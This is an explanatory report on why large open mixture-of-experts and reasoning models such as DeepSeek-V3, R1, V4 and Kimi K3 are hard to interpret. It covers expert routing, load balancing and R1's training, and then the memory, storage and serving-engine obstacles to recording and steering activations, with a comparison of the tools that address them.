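# Interpreting large open mixture-of-experts and reasoning models: what makes it hard

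## What are mixture-of-experts and reasoning models, and how are their internals studied?

Large language models are neural networks that predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They compute each prediction using billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that they learn during training. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can download it, run it and inspect every intermediate value. Researchers in the field of interpretability study these internal values to try to work out what a model represents and how it arrives at its output.

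Most interpretability methods were developed on small models that use all their parameters for every token and answer straight away. Most of the largest open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 are instead both mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which store far more parameters than they use for any one token, and reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a well-known MoE model, in December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model built from V3, a month later.

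### One token in a dense layer

All of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. In DeepSeek-V3, the vector has 7,168 entries and the stack has 61 layers (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total for each token the residual stream. An activation is a vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and the model draws its next token from those with high scores.

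Each layer makes two additions. Attention comes first and moves information between tokens: in "the trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", attention lets the vector for "it" take in information from "trophy". The feed-forward network comes second and works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a new list of values, the neurons, passes them through a non-linear function, and multiplies the result back down to the original size. If u is the token's vector after attention and F is the feed-forward network, the layer's output is

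h = u + F(u)

In a dense model, F is the same network for every token, and all of it runs every time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, uses all 405 billion parameters whether the token is a comma or part of a hard step in a proof.

### The same token in an MoE layer

An MoE layer leaves attention unchanged but replaces F with many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small network, called the router, that picks a few experts for each token. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that this design lets developers enlarge a model's capacity without a matching rise in computation per token. Mixtral-8x7B, an early open example, has 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion per token. In DeepSeek-V3, the first three layers use ordinary feed-forward networks and the other 58 are MoE layers.

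For an input vector x, the routed part of an MoE layer computes

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts i

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it. In V3, the calculation is as follows.

1. The router holds one learned vector eᵢ for each expert. It takes the dot product of x with eᵢ, which is large when the two point the same way, and squeezes the result into the range 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function: sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−x·eᵢ)).
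2. The k experts with the highest scores form the selected set. This is top-k selection. V3 has 256 routed experts in each MoE layer and k is 8, so 248 of them do nothing for this token.
3. The router divides each selected score by the sum of the selected scores, which makes the weights gᵢ add up to 1.
4. The selected experts process x, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights.

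V3 also has one shared expert per layer, which processes every token regardless of routing. The full layer therefore returns h = u + E_shared(u) + Σ gᵢ(u) Eᵢ(u).

A toy layer with four experts and top-2 selection shows the arithmetic. Let the token's vector be x = (2, 1) and the router's vectors be e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1), e₃ = (−1, 0) and e₄ = (0.5, −0.5). The dot products are 2, 1, −2 and 0.5, and the sigmoid turns them into scores of 0.881, 0.731, 0.119 and 0.622. The router selects experts 1 and 2, which have the highest scores, and divides each score by their sum to get weights of 0.881 / 1.612 = 0.546 and 0.731 / 1.612 = 0.454. Suppose expert 1 returns (1, 0) and expert 2 returns (−1, 2). The routed output is then 0.546 × (1, 0) + 0.454 × (−1, 2) = (0.093, 0.907). If a shared expert returns (0.5, 0.5), adding both outputs to x gives (2.593, 2.407).

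If the second entry of x falls from 1 to 0.6, expert 2's dot product falls to 0.6 and expert 4's rises to 0.7, so expert 4 takes second place. Expert 2 then contributes nothing to the output, and expert 4 contributes with a weight of 0.43. The switch happens when the entry crosses two thirds, and the layer's output jumps there however small the change in x. A dense feed-forward network has no such jumps. An explanation of an MoE layer therefore has to cover both what the chosen experts computed and why the router chose them.

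Each V3 expert has 2,048 neurons and three weight matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or about 44 million parameters. With 256 routed experts in each of 58 layers, the routed experts hold about 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. A single token uses 37 billion parameters, called the model's active parameters, and is processed by 8 of the 256 routed experts in each of these layers. There are about 410 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 256 in a single layer.

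Later models keep this formula but change some of its components. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the sigmoid with the square root of a softplus and puts experts in every layer. In the first three layers, a fixed hash of the token's identity assigns the experts, so routing there carries no information about context. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 increases the scale, with 896 routed experts per layer, of which 16 process each token alongside two shared experts.

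### Load balancing

Without a balancing mechanism, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then get most of the training and improve, so the router favors them even more, while the rest learn little. Engineers call this routing collapse. Imbalance also wastes hardware, because developers spread the experts over many GPUs, and the other GPUs have to wait for one with a popular expert. With perfectly even use, each of V3's routed experts would receive about 3% of the tokens.

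The older remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty in the training objective that grows as the load becomes more uneven. Too strong a penalty makes the model worse, because it pushes tokens away from the experts that would process them best. DeepSeek's engineers mostly replaced this penalty with an adjustment to how experts are selected. Each expert has a bias bᵢ, and the router picks the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. After every training step, the algorithm lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones by a small amount, 0.001 for most of V3's training. The weights gᵢ still come from the original scores sᵢ.

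In the toy layer, suppose that expert 2 has been receiving too many tokens and its bias has dropped to −0.15. Its adjusted score is 0.581, below expert 4's 0.622, so the token now goes to experts 1 and 4, with weights 0.586 and 0.414, even though the token itself hasn't changed. Because an expert can receive a token that another expert matched better, a researcher who assumes that routing reflects only what the token means will sometimes misread it.

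DeepSeek's team compared the two methods on a model with 229 billion parameters. The bias method did better on most benchmarks. It raised the score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 40.2 to 46.3, but lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 68.3 to 67.2. V3 still uses a very weak auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. It also restricts each token to experts on at most four servers, only to control network traffic. DeepSeek dropped that restriction in V4. Moonshot's engineers used a different method for K3, setting the allocation directly from the distribution of router scores.

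### Reasoning models and the training of R1

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before its answer. The trace can run to thousands of tokens and may contain calculations, false starts and checks. Each token becomes input for later tokens, so the trace is part of how the model computes its answer as well as text that people can read.

DeepSeek made R1 from V3-Base, the version of V3 trained to predict text but not yet trained as an assistant. In a first experiment, R1-Zero, it applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, without giving the model worked solutions to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, samples several answers to the same question and rewards each according to how far it beats the group's average. The survey *Reinforcement Learning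 for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes rewards based on simple rules, with a program that compared the final answer with the known one or ran the code, and checked that the output had the required format. R1-Zero learned to reason well, but its reasoning traces were hard to read and mixed languages.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out the four stages that the team used to repair this:

1. The team fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of example traces written in a readable, conversational style.
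2. A round of reinforcement learning improved the reasoning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. The resulting model generated many answers. The team kept the good ones, added data on writing and other tasks, and fine-tuned again on about 800,000 samples.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning covered all kinds of request and added rewards from neural networks that estimate what people prefer.

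The rule-based rewards depended on the answer, the format and the language, but not on whether the steps in the trace were correct or whether the model relied on them. This is one reason to be cautious about reading a trace as an explanation.

R1 has the same architecture as V3, so researchers can compare the two layer by layer and expert by expert. V3-Base is a cleaner comparison than the chat version of V3, because DeepSeek trained the chat version partly on output from an R1-series model, which gave it some of the reasoning style. DeepSeek also used R1's outputs to train six smaller dense models, based on Qwen and Llama, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Researchers often study these distilled models because they write traces much like R1's and need far less hardware.

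Reasoning is a standard part of newer models. Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers, and users can only set how much. For V4, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to match their predictions on text that the single model had generated. The V4 report also calls the specialist models "experts", but they are complete language models, unlike the experts inside an MoE layer.

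### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. For example, a researcher can collect activations h from true and false statements, then fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that the sigmoid of w·h + b predicts whether a statement is true. If the probe works on new statements, the activations contain that information in an accessible form, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

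Steering addresses that gap by intervening while the model runs. The researcher adds a vector v, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the residual stream and observes how the output changes. A common choice for v is the average activation on prompts that show some behaviour minus the average on prompts that do not.

A lens translates intermediate activations into words. The simplest version, the logit lens, applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. For the prompt "The capital of France is", it can show the layer at which "Paris" becomes the leading candidate. Other versions first learn a correction for each layer, because early activations may not yet be in the form that the final matrix was trained on.

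Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. For example, three concepts can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Activating one at strength 1 then produces a reading of −0.5 on each of the other two, and a function that sets negative values to zero removes these false readings. This works as long as few concepts are active at once. A vector with 7,168 entries has room for a very large number of directions that interfere only slightly with each other.

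Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to undo this packing. An SAE expands an activation into a much longer list of values, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from the few directions with nonzero values. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many directions at once. Any part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild stays unexplained. Researchers call each direction a feature and label it by reading the texts that activate it most. Ideally, each feature is monosemantic, meaning that it represents only one thing.

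A transcoder is similar in structure to an SAE, but it learns to produce a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input, again through a few active features. It therefore gives a readable substitute for a step of the computation, whereas an SAE describes what an activation contains.

Attribution graphs connect such steps. To build a graph for one prompt, a researcher replaces the feed-forward layers with transcoders, calculates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the predicted token, and keeps the strongest links. Some versions use neurons instead of features. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by suppressing a feature in that model and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

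### The models

The table covers the main open-weight models in the research and one large dense model for comparison. The figures for DeepSeek's models come from its technical reports. Those for Kimi K2 come from *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) and are slightly more exact than the rounded 1 trillion and 32 billion in *Kimi K2* (2025). The figures for Kimi K3 are the same in the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), and the model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. Meta published the figures for Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba those for Qwen3, OpenAI those for gpt-oss and Z.ai those for GLM-5.

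| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts per MoE layer | Chosen per token | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 405B | none (dense) | – | July 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 671B | 37B | 256 | 8 | December 2024 and January 2025 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400B | 17B | 128 | 1 | April 2025 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235B | 22B | 128 | 8 | April 2025 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04T | 32.6B | 384 | 8 | July 2025 |
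| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 5.1B | 128 | 4 | August 2025 |
| GLM-5 | 744B | 40B | 256 | 8 | February 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B | 13B | 256 | 6 | 2026 (report: June) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 49B | 384 | 6 | 2026 (report: June) |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 104B | 896 | 16 | July 2026 |

Kimi K3 has about seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but uses about a quarter as many per token. The share of parameters used per token in the MoE models ranges from about 3% in Kimi K2 and V4-Pro to 9% in Qwen3.

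Several larger or newer releases followed in the autumn of 2026. DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash on 10 September. It has 552 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active while the model reads its input and 16 billion while it writes, so a single active-parameter count no longer describes it. Meta's Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October with 816 billion total and 42 billion active parameters, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026). Two weeks later the French company Mistral released the weights of the 1-trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). In early November Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*). According to the Chinese news site IT之家, it is K3 with further training and some attention layers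 replaced, and has the same total and active size.

Every method above is harder to apply to these models. Their size is the first obstacle, because a researcher must run a model before recording anything from it, and Kimi (2026) recommends at least 64 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) for K3. Routing sends neighbouring tokens through different parameters, so an explanation that holds for one token may involve experts that the next token doesn't use. The architecture is also moving away from the one researchers designed their tools for. V4 compresses the record of earlier tokens that attention uses, and has four parallel residual streams where older models have one. Reasoning traces run to thousands of tokens, while an attribution graph usually explains a single predicted token. Most of the evidence that the methods work comes from small dense models, including the distilled versions of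 R1, so it is unclear how much of it applies to a model a hundred times larger.

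## What does it take to run such a model and record its internal states?

### Memory and computation

An MoE model needs memory for all of its parameters, although it computes with only a few of them at a time. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek released most of them at one byte each, so the weights take up about 671 GB. A common type of server has eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in total, which is too little. A server with eight of Nvidia's 141 GB H200 GPUs has 1,128 GB. That is enough for V3 at one byte per parameter, but not at the two bytes usual in research code, which would take 1,342 GB.

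The weights share this memory with the KV cache, which stores the vectors that attention will need again for every earlier token. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of texts in progress. Recording activations takes further space to hold them before they leave the GPU.

Computation depends on the active parameters instead. Each one accounts for roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so V3, with 37 billion active parameters, performs about 74 billion operations per token. The dense Llama 3.1 405B performs about 810 billion, eleven times as many, even though it needs 40% less memory than V3.

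The table applies the same arithmetic to other large models. The number of H200s covers the weights alone, at one byte per parameter.

| Model | Weights at two bytes | Weights at one byte | H200s for the weights | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 405 GB | 3 | 810 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 5 | 74 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 2,080 GB | 1,040 GB | 8 | 65 billion |
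| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3,200 GB | 1,600 GB | 12 | 98 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 20 | 208 billion |

A V3 token uses only 8 of the 256 routed experts in a layer, but the next token usually needs different ones, so it helps to keep them all in GPU memory. If routing were even and independent between tokens, n tokens would use a share of 1 − (1 − 8/256)ⁿ of a layer's experts, which is 27% for 10 tokens and 96% for 100. Real tokens probably overlap more, but even a short text uses a large part of the model. Some people keep the experts in the computer's ordinary memory and copy them to the GPU as required. For V3 that can require moving about 20 GB per token, which takes about a third of a second over a connection that carries 64 GB per second. This delay is tolerable for a few prompts but makes processing billions of tokens impractical.

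### Storing activations

Some methods need billions of tokens. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that a useful sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires activations from tens of millions of tokens for a small model and billions for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. Goodfire recorded activations from 3 billion tokens.

A single V3 activation has 7,168 entries of two bytes each, or about 14 KB. The text of the token itself takes about four bytes. At one layer, 3 billion tokens therefore come to 43 TB, and at all 61 layers to 2.6 petabytes (2,600 TB). In an MoE model there is also the routing to record, and the work of the separate experts:

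| Recorded from DeepSeek-V3 | Per token | For 3 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the chosen experts, 58 MoE layers | 0.9 KB | 2.8 TB |
| Residual stream, one layer | 14.3 KB | 43 TB |
| Router scores for all 256 experts, 58 layers | 29.7 KB | 89 TB |
| Residual stream, all 61 layers | 874 KB | 2.6 PB |
| Neurons of the nine experts that run, 58 layers | 2.1 MB | 6.4 PB |
| Separate outputs of the eight routed experts, 58 layers | 6.7 MB | 20 PB |

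Storing the routing choices, meaning which experts ran in every layer, takes a fifteenth of the space needed for the residual stream at one layer. Storing the experts' separate outputs takes about 460 times as much space as that one layer's residual stream.

Researchers can avoid storing the largest items by recomputing them. The input to an MoE layer takes only 14 KB per token, and the layer's weights, about 11 GB at one byte each, fit on one GPU. Running the layer again on its recorded input gives the router scores, the neuron activations and each expert's output. If the recording instead holds the residual stream between layers, the researcher first has to run the next layer's attention, which needs the activations of all earlier tokens in the text. The recomputed routing may occasionally differ from the original, because a small rounding difference can change which expert is selected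 when two have almost the same score.

Another way to save space is to use each activation as soon as the model produces it and then delete it. This suits probes and also works for training an SAE, but every new training run requires running the large model again. Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* describes the same choice for engineers who train draft models, which are small models that speed up a large model by predicting its next tokens. These engineers either save the activations to disk beforehand or generate them during training.

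Most experiments need far less data. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) calculates storage as the number of tokens times the vector's length, the number of layers and the number of kinds of activation. For 1,500 tokens of Llama 3.1 70B, with vectors of 8,192 entries and 80 layers, this gives 983 million numbers per kind, or 1.97 GB. The whole residual stream for a 10,000-token reasoning trace from R1 takes 8.7 GB, which fits on a laptop.

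### Gradients and low-precision weights

Many methods for tracing a computation use gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an activation changed slightly. A backward pass computes them, working from the output towards the input. Computing gradients only for activations takes about as much computation as the forward pass. Most interpretability work does not need gradients for the weights, which would take about as much computation again and produce a number for each of the 671 billion parameters.

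Memory is a greater difficulty, because the backward pass reuses intermediate values that ordinary text generation discards. Each V3 expert computes two lists of 2,048 values, passes one through a non-linear function and multiplies the result by the other, and the backward pass needs both lists. For the nine experts that process a token in each of 58 layers, these lists take up 4.3 MB per token, or 43 GB for a 10,000-token trace, not counting the values stored for attention. A researcher can instead keep only the residual stream between layers and recompute the rest of each layer when the backward pass reaches it. This reduces the 43 GB to 8.7 GB plus one layer's working values, but requires roughly one more forward pass.

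Low precision also causes trouble for gradients when the model rounds its activations, as V3 does before most of its matrix multiplications. Rounding only the weights doesn't cause this problem, because gradients still pass through the matrix normally. In V3's eight-bit format, values between 1 and 2 are 0.125 apart, so 1.10 and 1.15 both round to 1.125. Moving from one to the other changes nothing downstream, so the true gradient is zero. At 1.1875, the rounded value jumps to 1.25 and the gradient is undefined. The usual workaround is to compute the backward pass as if the rounding had not happened. This gives usable gradients, but they are for a smoothed version of the model, not the one that produced the text.

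The fast eight-bit and four-bit routines that run these models often have no backward pass, so they can't compute gradients. A researcher can convert the weights to 16 bits and run the model in ordinary code, but this doubles the memory needed for V3's eight-bit weights and quadruples it for four-bit weights. A V3 job that fit on one H200 server then needs two.

### Why a simple hook fails in a serving engine

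Recording a small model's internal states takes a few lines of code. PyTorch, the library researchers use to write most models, lets them attach a function called a hook to any module of a network. Each time the module runs, PyTorch passes its output to the hook, which can save or change it. This works well when a program processes one set of texts at a time on one GPU.

Large models need a serving engine to run at a useful speed, and these engines violate almost every assumption that the hook relies on. *vLLM Hook* is an IBM plug-in for one such engine, vLLM. Its paper, *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), attributes part of the efficiency gain to disabling features that developers can program while building a model. Goodfire encountered the following obstacles in SGLang, a similar engine.

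Engines merge tokens from many requests into one list to keep the GPUs busy. If requests A, B and C contribute 5, 3 and 4 tokens, the hook receives a 12-row table that doesn't mark row 6 as the first token of B. By the next step, C may have finished and another request may have taken its place.

Long prompts cause a related problem, because the engine processes them in chunks. With chunks of 2,000 tokens, the activation for token 4,500 arrives in the third chunk, at position 500. Some tokens produce no activation, because when two requests start with the same text, the engine can reuse the KV cache from one for the other and skip the computation. vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay* describes routing records in which −1 marks these skipped positions.

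The engine also divides each layer's weights among several GPUs. If one GPU computes the partial result (1, 2) and another computes (3, −1), the layer's output is their sum, (4, 1). A hook that saves the vectors before the GPUs add them records only the partial results. After the addition, every GPU holds the full output, so a hook that runs on all of them saves duplicate copies.

Pre-recorded execution graphs are harder to work around. Normally, the computer's main processor (CPU) sends each operation to the GPU separately, which takes time. An engine can record the whole sequence once, as a CUDA graph, and replay it without involving the CPU. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) explains that the replay uses fixed memory addresses and data sizes. A Python hook runs on the CPU, so it does not run during the replay. The researcher must either build the copying operation into the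 graph or switch the graphs off and accept slower generation.

Some values never exist in a form that a hook could copy. FlashAttention, the standard fast method for attention, processes the scores between tokens in small blocks and discards each block before the next, so the full table of scores never reaches the GPU's main memory. Inference engines similarly compute all the experts of a layer in one combined operation, and some low-precision versions also select the experts inside that operation. An individual expert, which may be what an interpretability researcher cares about most, is then not a separate module that a hook can be attached to.

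Recording internal states can change a model's output. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of a small dense model, Qwen3-0.6B, with and without recording at each point. Recording at most points left the output identical to the last bit. At 16-bit precision, though, recording attention's query and key vectors changed it slightly, because the engine had to write out values that it would otherwise have passed directly to the next operation. Such differences are usually harmless in a dense model, but in an MoE model they could send a token to a different expert when two experts' scores are nearly tied, so researchers should check that routing is the same with and without recording.

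### Recording 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire dealt with these problems by modifying SGLang, and kept the changes small by limiting what it recorded. It recorded the residual stream at only one layer, just after the GPUs had combined their partial results, so it did not need to assemble fragments. It also recorded only while the model processed input text, not while it generated output.

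A transformer processes existing text much faster than it generates new text, because it can process all the existing tokens together but must generate new ones one at a time. Researchers can therefore have the model generate its reasoning traces first, then feed them back in and record the activations in a single pass. Execution graphs mainly speed up generation, so Goodfire could also leave them out.

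The recording itself runs in three steps, which keep the slow work away from the model:

1. The GPU copies each activation into a reserved area of its own memory. This is quick, and the model carries on with the next layer.
2. A separate program thread moves the copy from the GPU to the computer's main memory.
3. Another thread separates the merged batches into individual texts, labels each activation with its text and position, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

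One server with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second with recording on. At that speed, 3 billion tokens take about 60 hours on one server, or six hours on ten. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken nearly a week. At 100 tokens per second, a plausible speed for unoptimised code, the job would take 347 days. Compression reduced the data by roughly a quarter, to about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token.

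Goodfire used the recording to train an SAE and then steer the model. This shows that size alone no longer prevents this kind of work on a trillion-parameter model. However, the recording covers only one layer and does not include routing or expert outputs. At 14,000 tokens per second, one layer produces about 200 MB of data per second on each server, which ordinary fast disks can write. All 61 layers would produce about 12 GB per second. Yu and colleagues found that a model recorded with their tool, DMI-Lib, ran at nearly its normal speed until the data exceeded what the connection between GPU and CPU could carry. Beyond that point, the researcher has to slow the model down or drop some data.

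Feeding a finished trace back in also relies on the model computing the same thing when it reads a token as when it generates it. Most transformers do, apart from rounding, because the computation at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is an exception because it uses more parameters when generating than when reading. To study how it produced a trace, researchers would have to record its internal states during generation or make the engine process the trace in generation mode.

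### Keeping track of requests with vLLM-Lens

Cooney's *vLLM-lens* is a general tool for reading and changing the residual stream of models that run on vLLM, whereas Goodfire built its system for one job. The tool is an open-source plug-in, and the UK government hosts its code. A researcher sends a normal request and adds an instruction, such as "return the activations at layer 21" or "add this vector at layer 15".

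The plug-in solves the batching problem with two lists that vLLM already keeps, one of where each request starts in the merged batch and one identifying each request. In the earlier example, the lists show that A has rows 1 to 5, B has rows 6 to 8, and C has rows 9 to 12. If B needs steering and C needs its activations recorded, the plug-in adds the steering vector to rows 6 to 8, copies rows 9 to 12, and leaves A's rows unchanged. One batch can therefore combine probes, steering and ordinary conversation.

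When a layer runs on several GPUs, the plug-in copies the residual stream from only one of them, because they all hold the same one after combining their partial results. It has to add a steering vector on every GPU, or they would continue with different residual streams for the same token. The plug-in compresses the copied activations without loss and holds them in main memory until the request finishes. It also removes activations for surplus tokens, since vLLM sometimes computes slightly past the end of a response.

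vLLM-Lens's developers tested its speed by generating 1,000 responses with OPT-30B, a dense model from 2022, and recording one layer for every token. On a single GPU, it was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face's Transformers library with hooks, 10.6 times faster than the version of NNsight that runs on vLLM, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM with no recording.

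The developers note several caveats to these figures. They had tuned vLLM-Lens on the same computing cluster that they used for the test, and they did not test NNsight's ability to run experiments remotely. The NNsight result was for version 0.6.3. A newer version in development matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. The developers expect vLLM-Lens to have a larger advantage in safety audits that apply different methods to different requests, which the test did not include.

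In a second test, more relevant to large MoE models, the developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing examples, using servers with four H100 GPUs each. The last column is the number of GPUs multiplied by the running time.

| Model | Total parameters | GPUs | Minutes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 2 | 1:58 | 0.07 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 4 | 1:56 | 0.13 |
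| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671B | 16 | 3:22 | 0.90 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1T | 16 | 4:26 | 1.18 |
| GLM-5 | 744B | 20 | 5:43 | 1.91 |

The test shows that a complete probe evaluation on a trillion-parameter model takes less than five minutes and little more than one GPU-hour. The difficulty is getting 16 suitable GPUs at once. Using two GPUs for eight times as long would not work, because the model does not fit in their memory. The test has no comparison with other tools, because NNsight on vLLM ran out of memory across several servers even with small models.

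### Tools that favour flexibility

vLLM-Lens reads and changes only the residual stream, and a researcher who wants anything else has to edit its source code. TransformerLens, an older library that many interpretability researchers learned on, takes the opposite approach. Its developers write their own version of each model architecture, with named access points at most steps of the computation. The names are the same from model to model, so code for one often works on another. This is convenient for small models, but a new architecture needs a new implementation, and the library lacks the serving engines' methods for fast generation. Blum and colleagues judge that both TransformerLens and NNsight slow a model down too much for use in production.

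NNsight works with the model's existing PyTorch code. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it on Llama 3.1 8B with the prompt "The truth is the". Three lines of code set three neurons in layer 16 to a value of 10, and the model then completes the prompt with "lie". Before running these lines, NNsight turns them into an intervention graph, a description of which values to read from the model, what to do with them and where to put the results. It then runs the graph together with the model, on the researcher's own computer or a remote one.

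Because the graph is separate from the model, many people can share one copy of the model. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps large models loaded and runs the graphs that researchers send. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that set-up time on an ordinary academic cluster rises almost in proportion to model size, because each user has to load the weights. NDIF's users skip that step. NDIF also ran interventions much faster than Petals, a network that spreads a model over volunteers' computers and has to send activations back and forth between them.

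NNsight can read the input and output of every PyTorch module, change weights and compute gradients, which makes it the most flexible of the tools here for large models. It can access routers and experts wherever the model's code defines them as separate modules. NDIF has a narrower choice of models. Its page *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* shows Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-20b, the older GPT-J-6B and an image generator. The NDIF guide for new users also mentions "DeepSeek-R1 models", which could mean the full model, the distilled ones or both. Neither page mentions Kimi K2, Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4.

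Desai and colleagues' system solves a narrower problem, applying the logit lens and steering to models that need several GPUs. For Llama 3.1 70B, the logit lens turns an activation of 8,192 numbers into about 128,000 vocabulary scores. To save space, the system stores only the activations during generation, converts them to scores afterwards and keeps the few highest. It also avoids running the model again for each layer, which the comparison tool had to do. On Llama 3.1 8B, speed rose from 0.6 to 25 tokens per second.

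The paper tests no MoE models, only five dense models of up to 70 billion parameters, on four GPUs with 48 GB each. Some of its numbers are also unreliable. One table caption still includes an instruction to replace dummy values with measured results. The time for 1,500 tokens on the 70B model is 75 seconds in the text and 61.3 seconds in a table. Another table reports steering at layers 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers. Delaying the conversion to vocabulary scores is still a sound idea, and others can use it on MoE models.

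### Tools that read more from a serving engine

vLLM now has a built-in way to extract activations, which Schmitt-Ulms and other engineers designed mainly for training draft models. It presents the recorder to vLLM as if it were a draft model, so the engine sends it activations and manages their memory through existing code. At the time of Schmitt-Ulms's description, it saved activations only for the prompt and not for generated tokens, ran on a single server, and held up other work while writing to disk. For a reasoning model, a researcher would have to submit each finished trace as a new prompt.

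ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, written by DMI-Lib's developers, compares DMI-Lib with vLLM's recording feature on the dense model Qwen3-4B. vLLM's feature recorded 37 activations per request, all from the residual stream. DMI-Lib recorded at about 438 points, including attention's internal vectors and the inputs and outputs of the feed-forward layers, producing about 13 times as much data per token. DMI-Lib also records during generation. Yu and colleagues found that it slowed the model by 0.4% to 6.8% when processing texts in bulk and by about 6% when serving users. Neither tool can read attention scores, because FlashAttention discards them.

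Two other tools give researchers access to attention data. IBM's *vLLM.hook* exposes attention patterns, individual attention heads and activations, and also supports steering. OrigaMI, built by Blum and colleagues, replaces FlashAttention with a modified version that computes attention as usual but saves any score above a chosen threshold. OrigaMI can also insert a researcher's operations into the pre-recorded execution graph and turn them on or off for each request.

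Neuronpedia, a website that offers interpretability tools and data, runs on interp-engine, which it released in August 2026. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, describes 34 standard points for reading and changing activations. These points are the same for every architecture from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, and they cover models with several parallel residual streams, such as DeepSeek-V4. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers, and about 7 times the speed in a demonstration that applied a lens while the model generated text.

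Lin's team also compared interp-engine's output with that of other tools on more than 50 models. They found several cases where other tools gave incorrect results, and helped correct them. Lin does not identify the tools or the errors, so readers cannot tell whether any published finding depended on them. Still, such errors are a reason to check a fast engine's activations against those from a slow, simple implementation before drawing conclusions. A tool that mislabels layers or positions might not crash, but it could produce a weak probe, and a researcher might attribute that weakness to the model.

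### Access to routers and experts

Most of these tools treat an MoE layer as a single block with one input and one output. That is enough for probes, lenses and steering on the residual stream, which is why those methods reached trillion-parameter models first, but it doesn't show what the router or any particular expert did.

vLLM's routing record fills part of this gap. For every token and every MoE layer, it returns the identity of the chosen experts. The engineers built it for reinforcement learning, where the training software has to reproduce the routing that occurred when the model wrote its answer. It makes vLLM about 2% slower and left the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, unchanged. The record does not include the router's scores, so a researcher can't tell a clear choice from a near tie, or see which experts narrowly missed selection. It also omits the experts' outputs.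 vLLM rejects the setting when the model's layers are divided into stages on different GPUs, which is how the developers of vLLM-Lens ran DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 across four servers.

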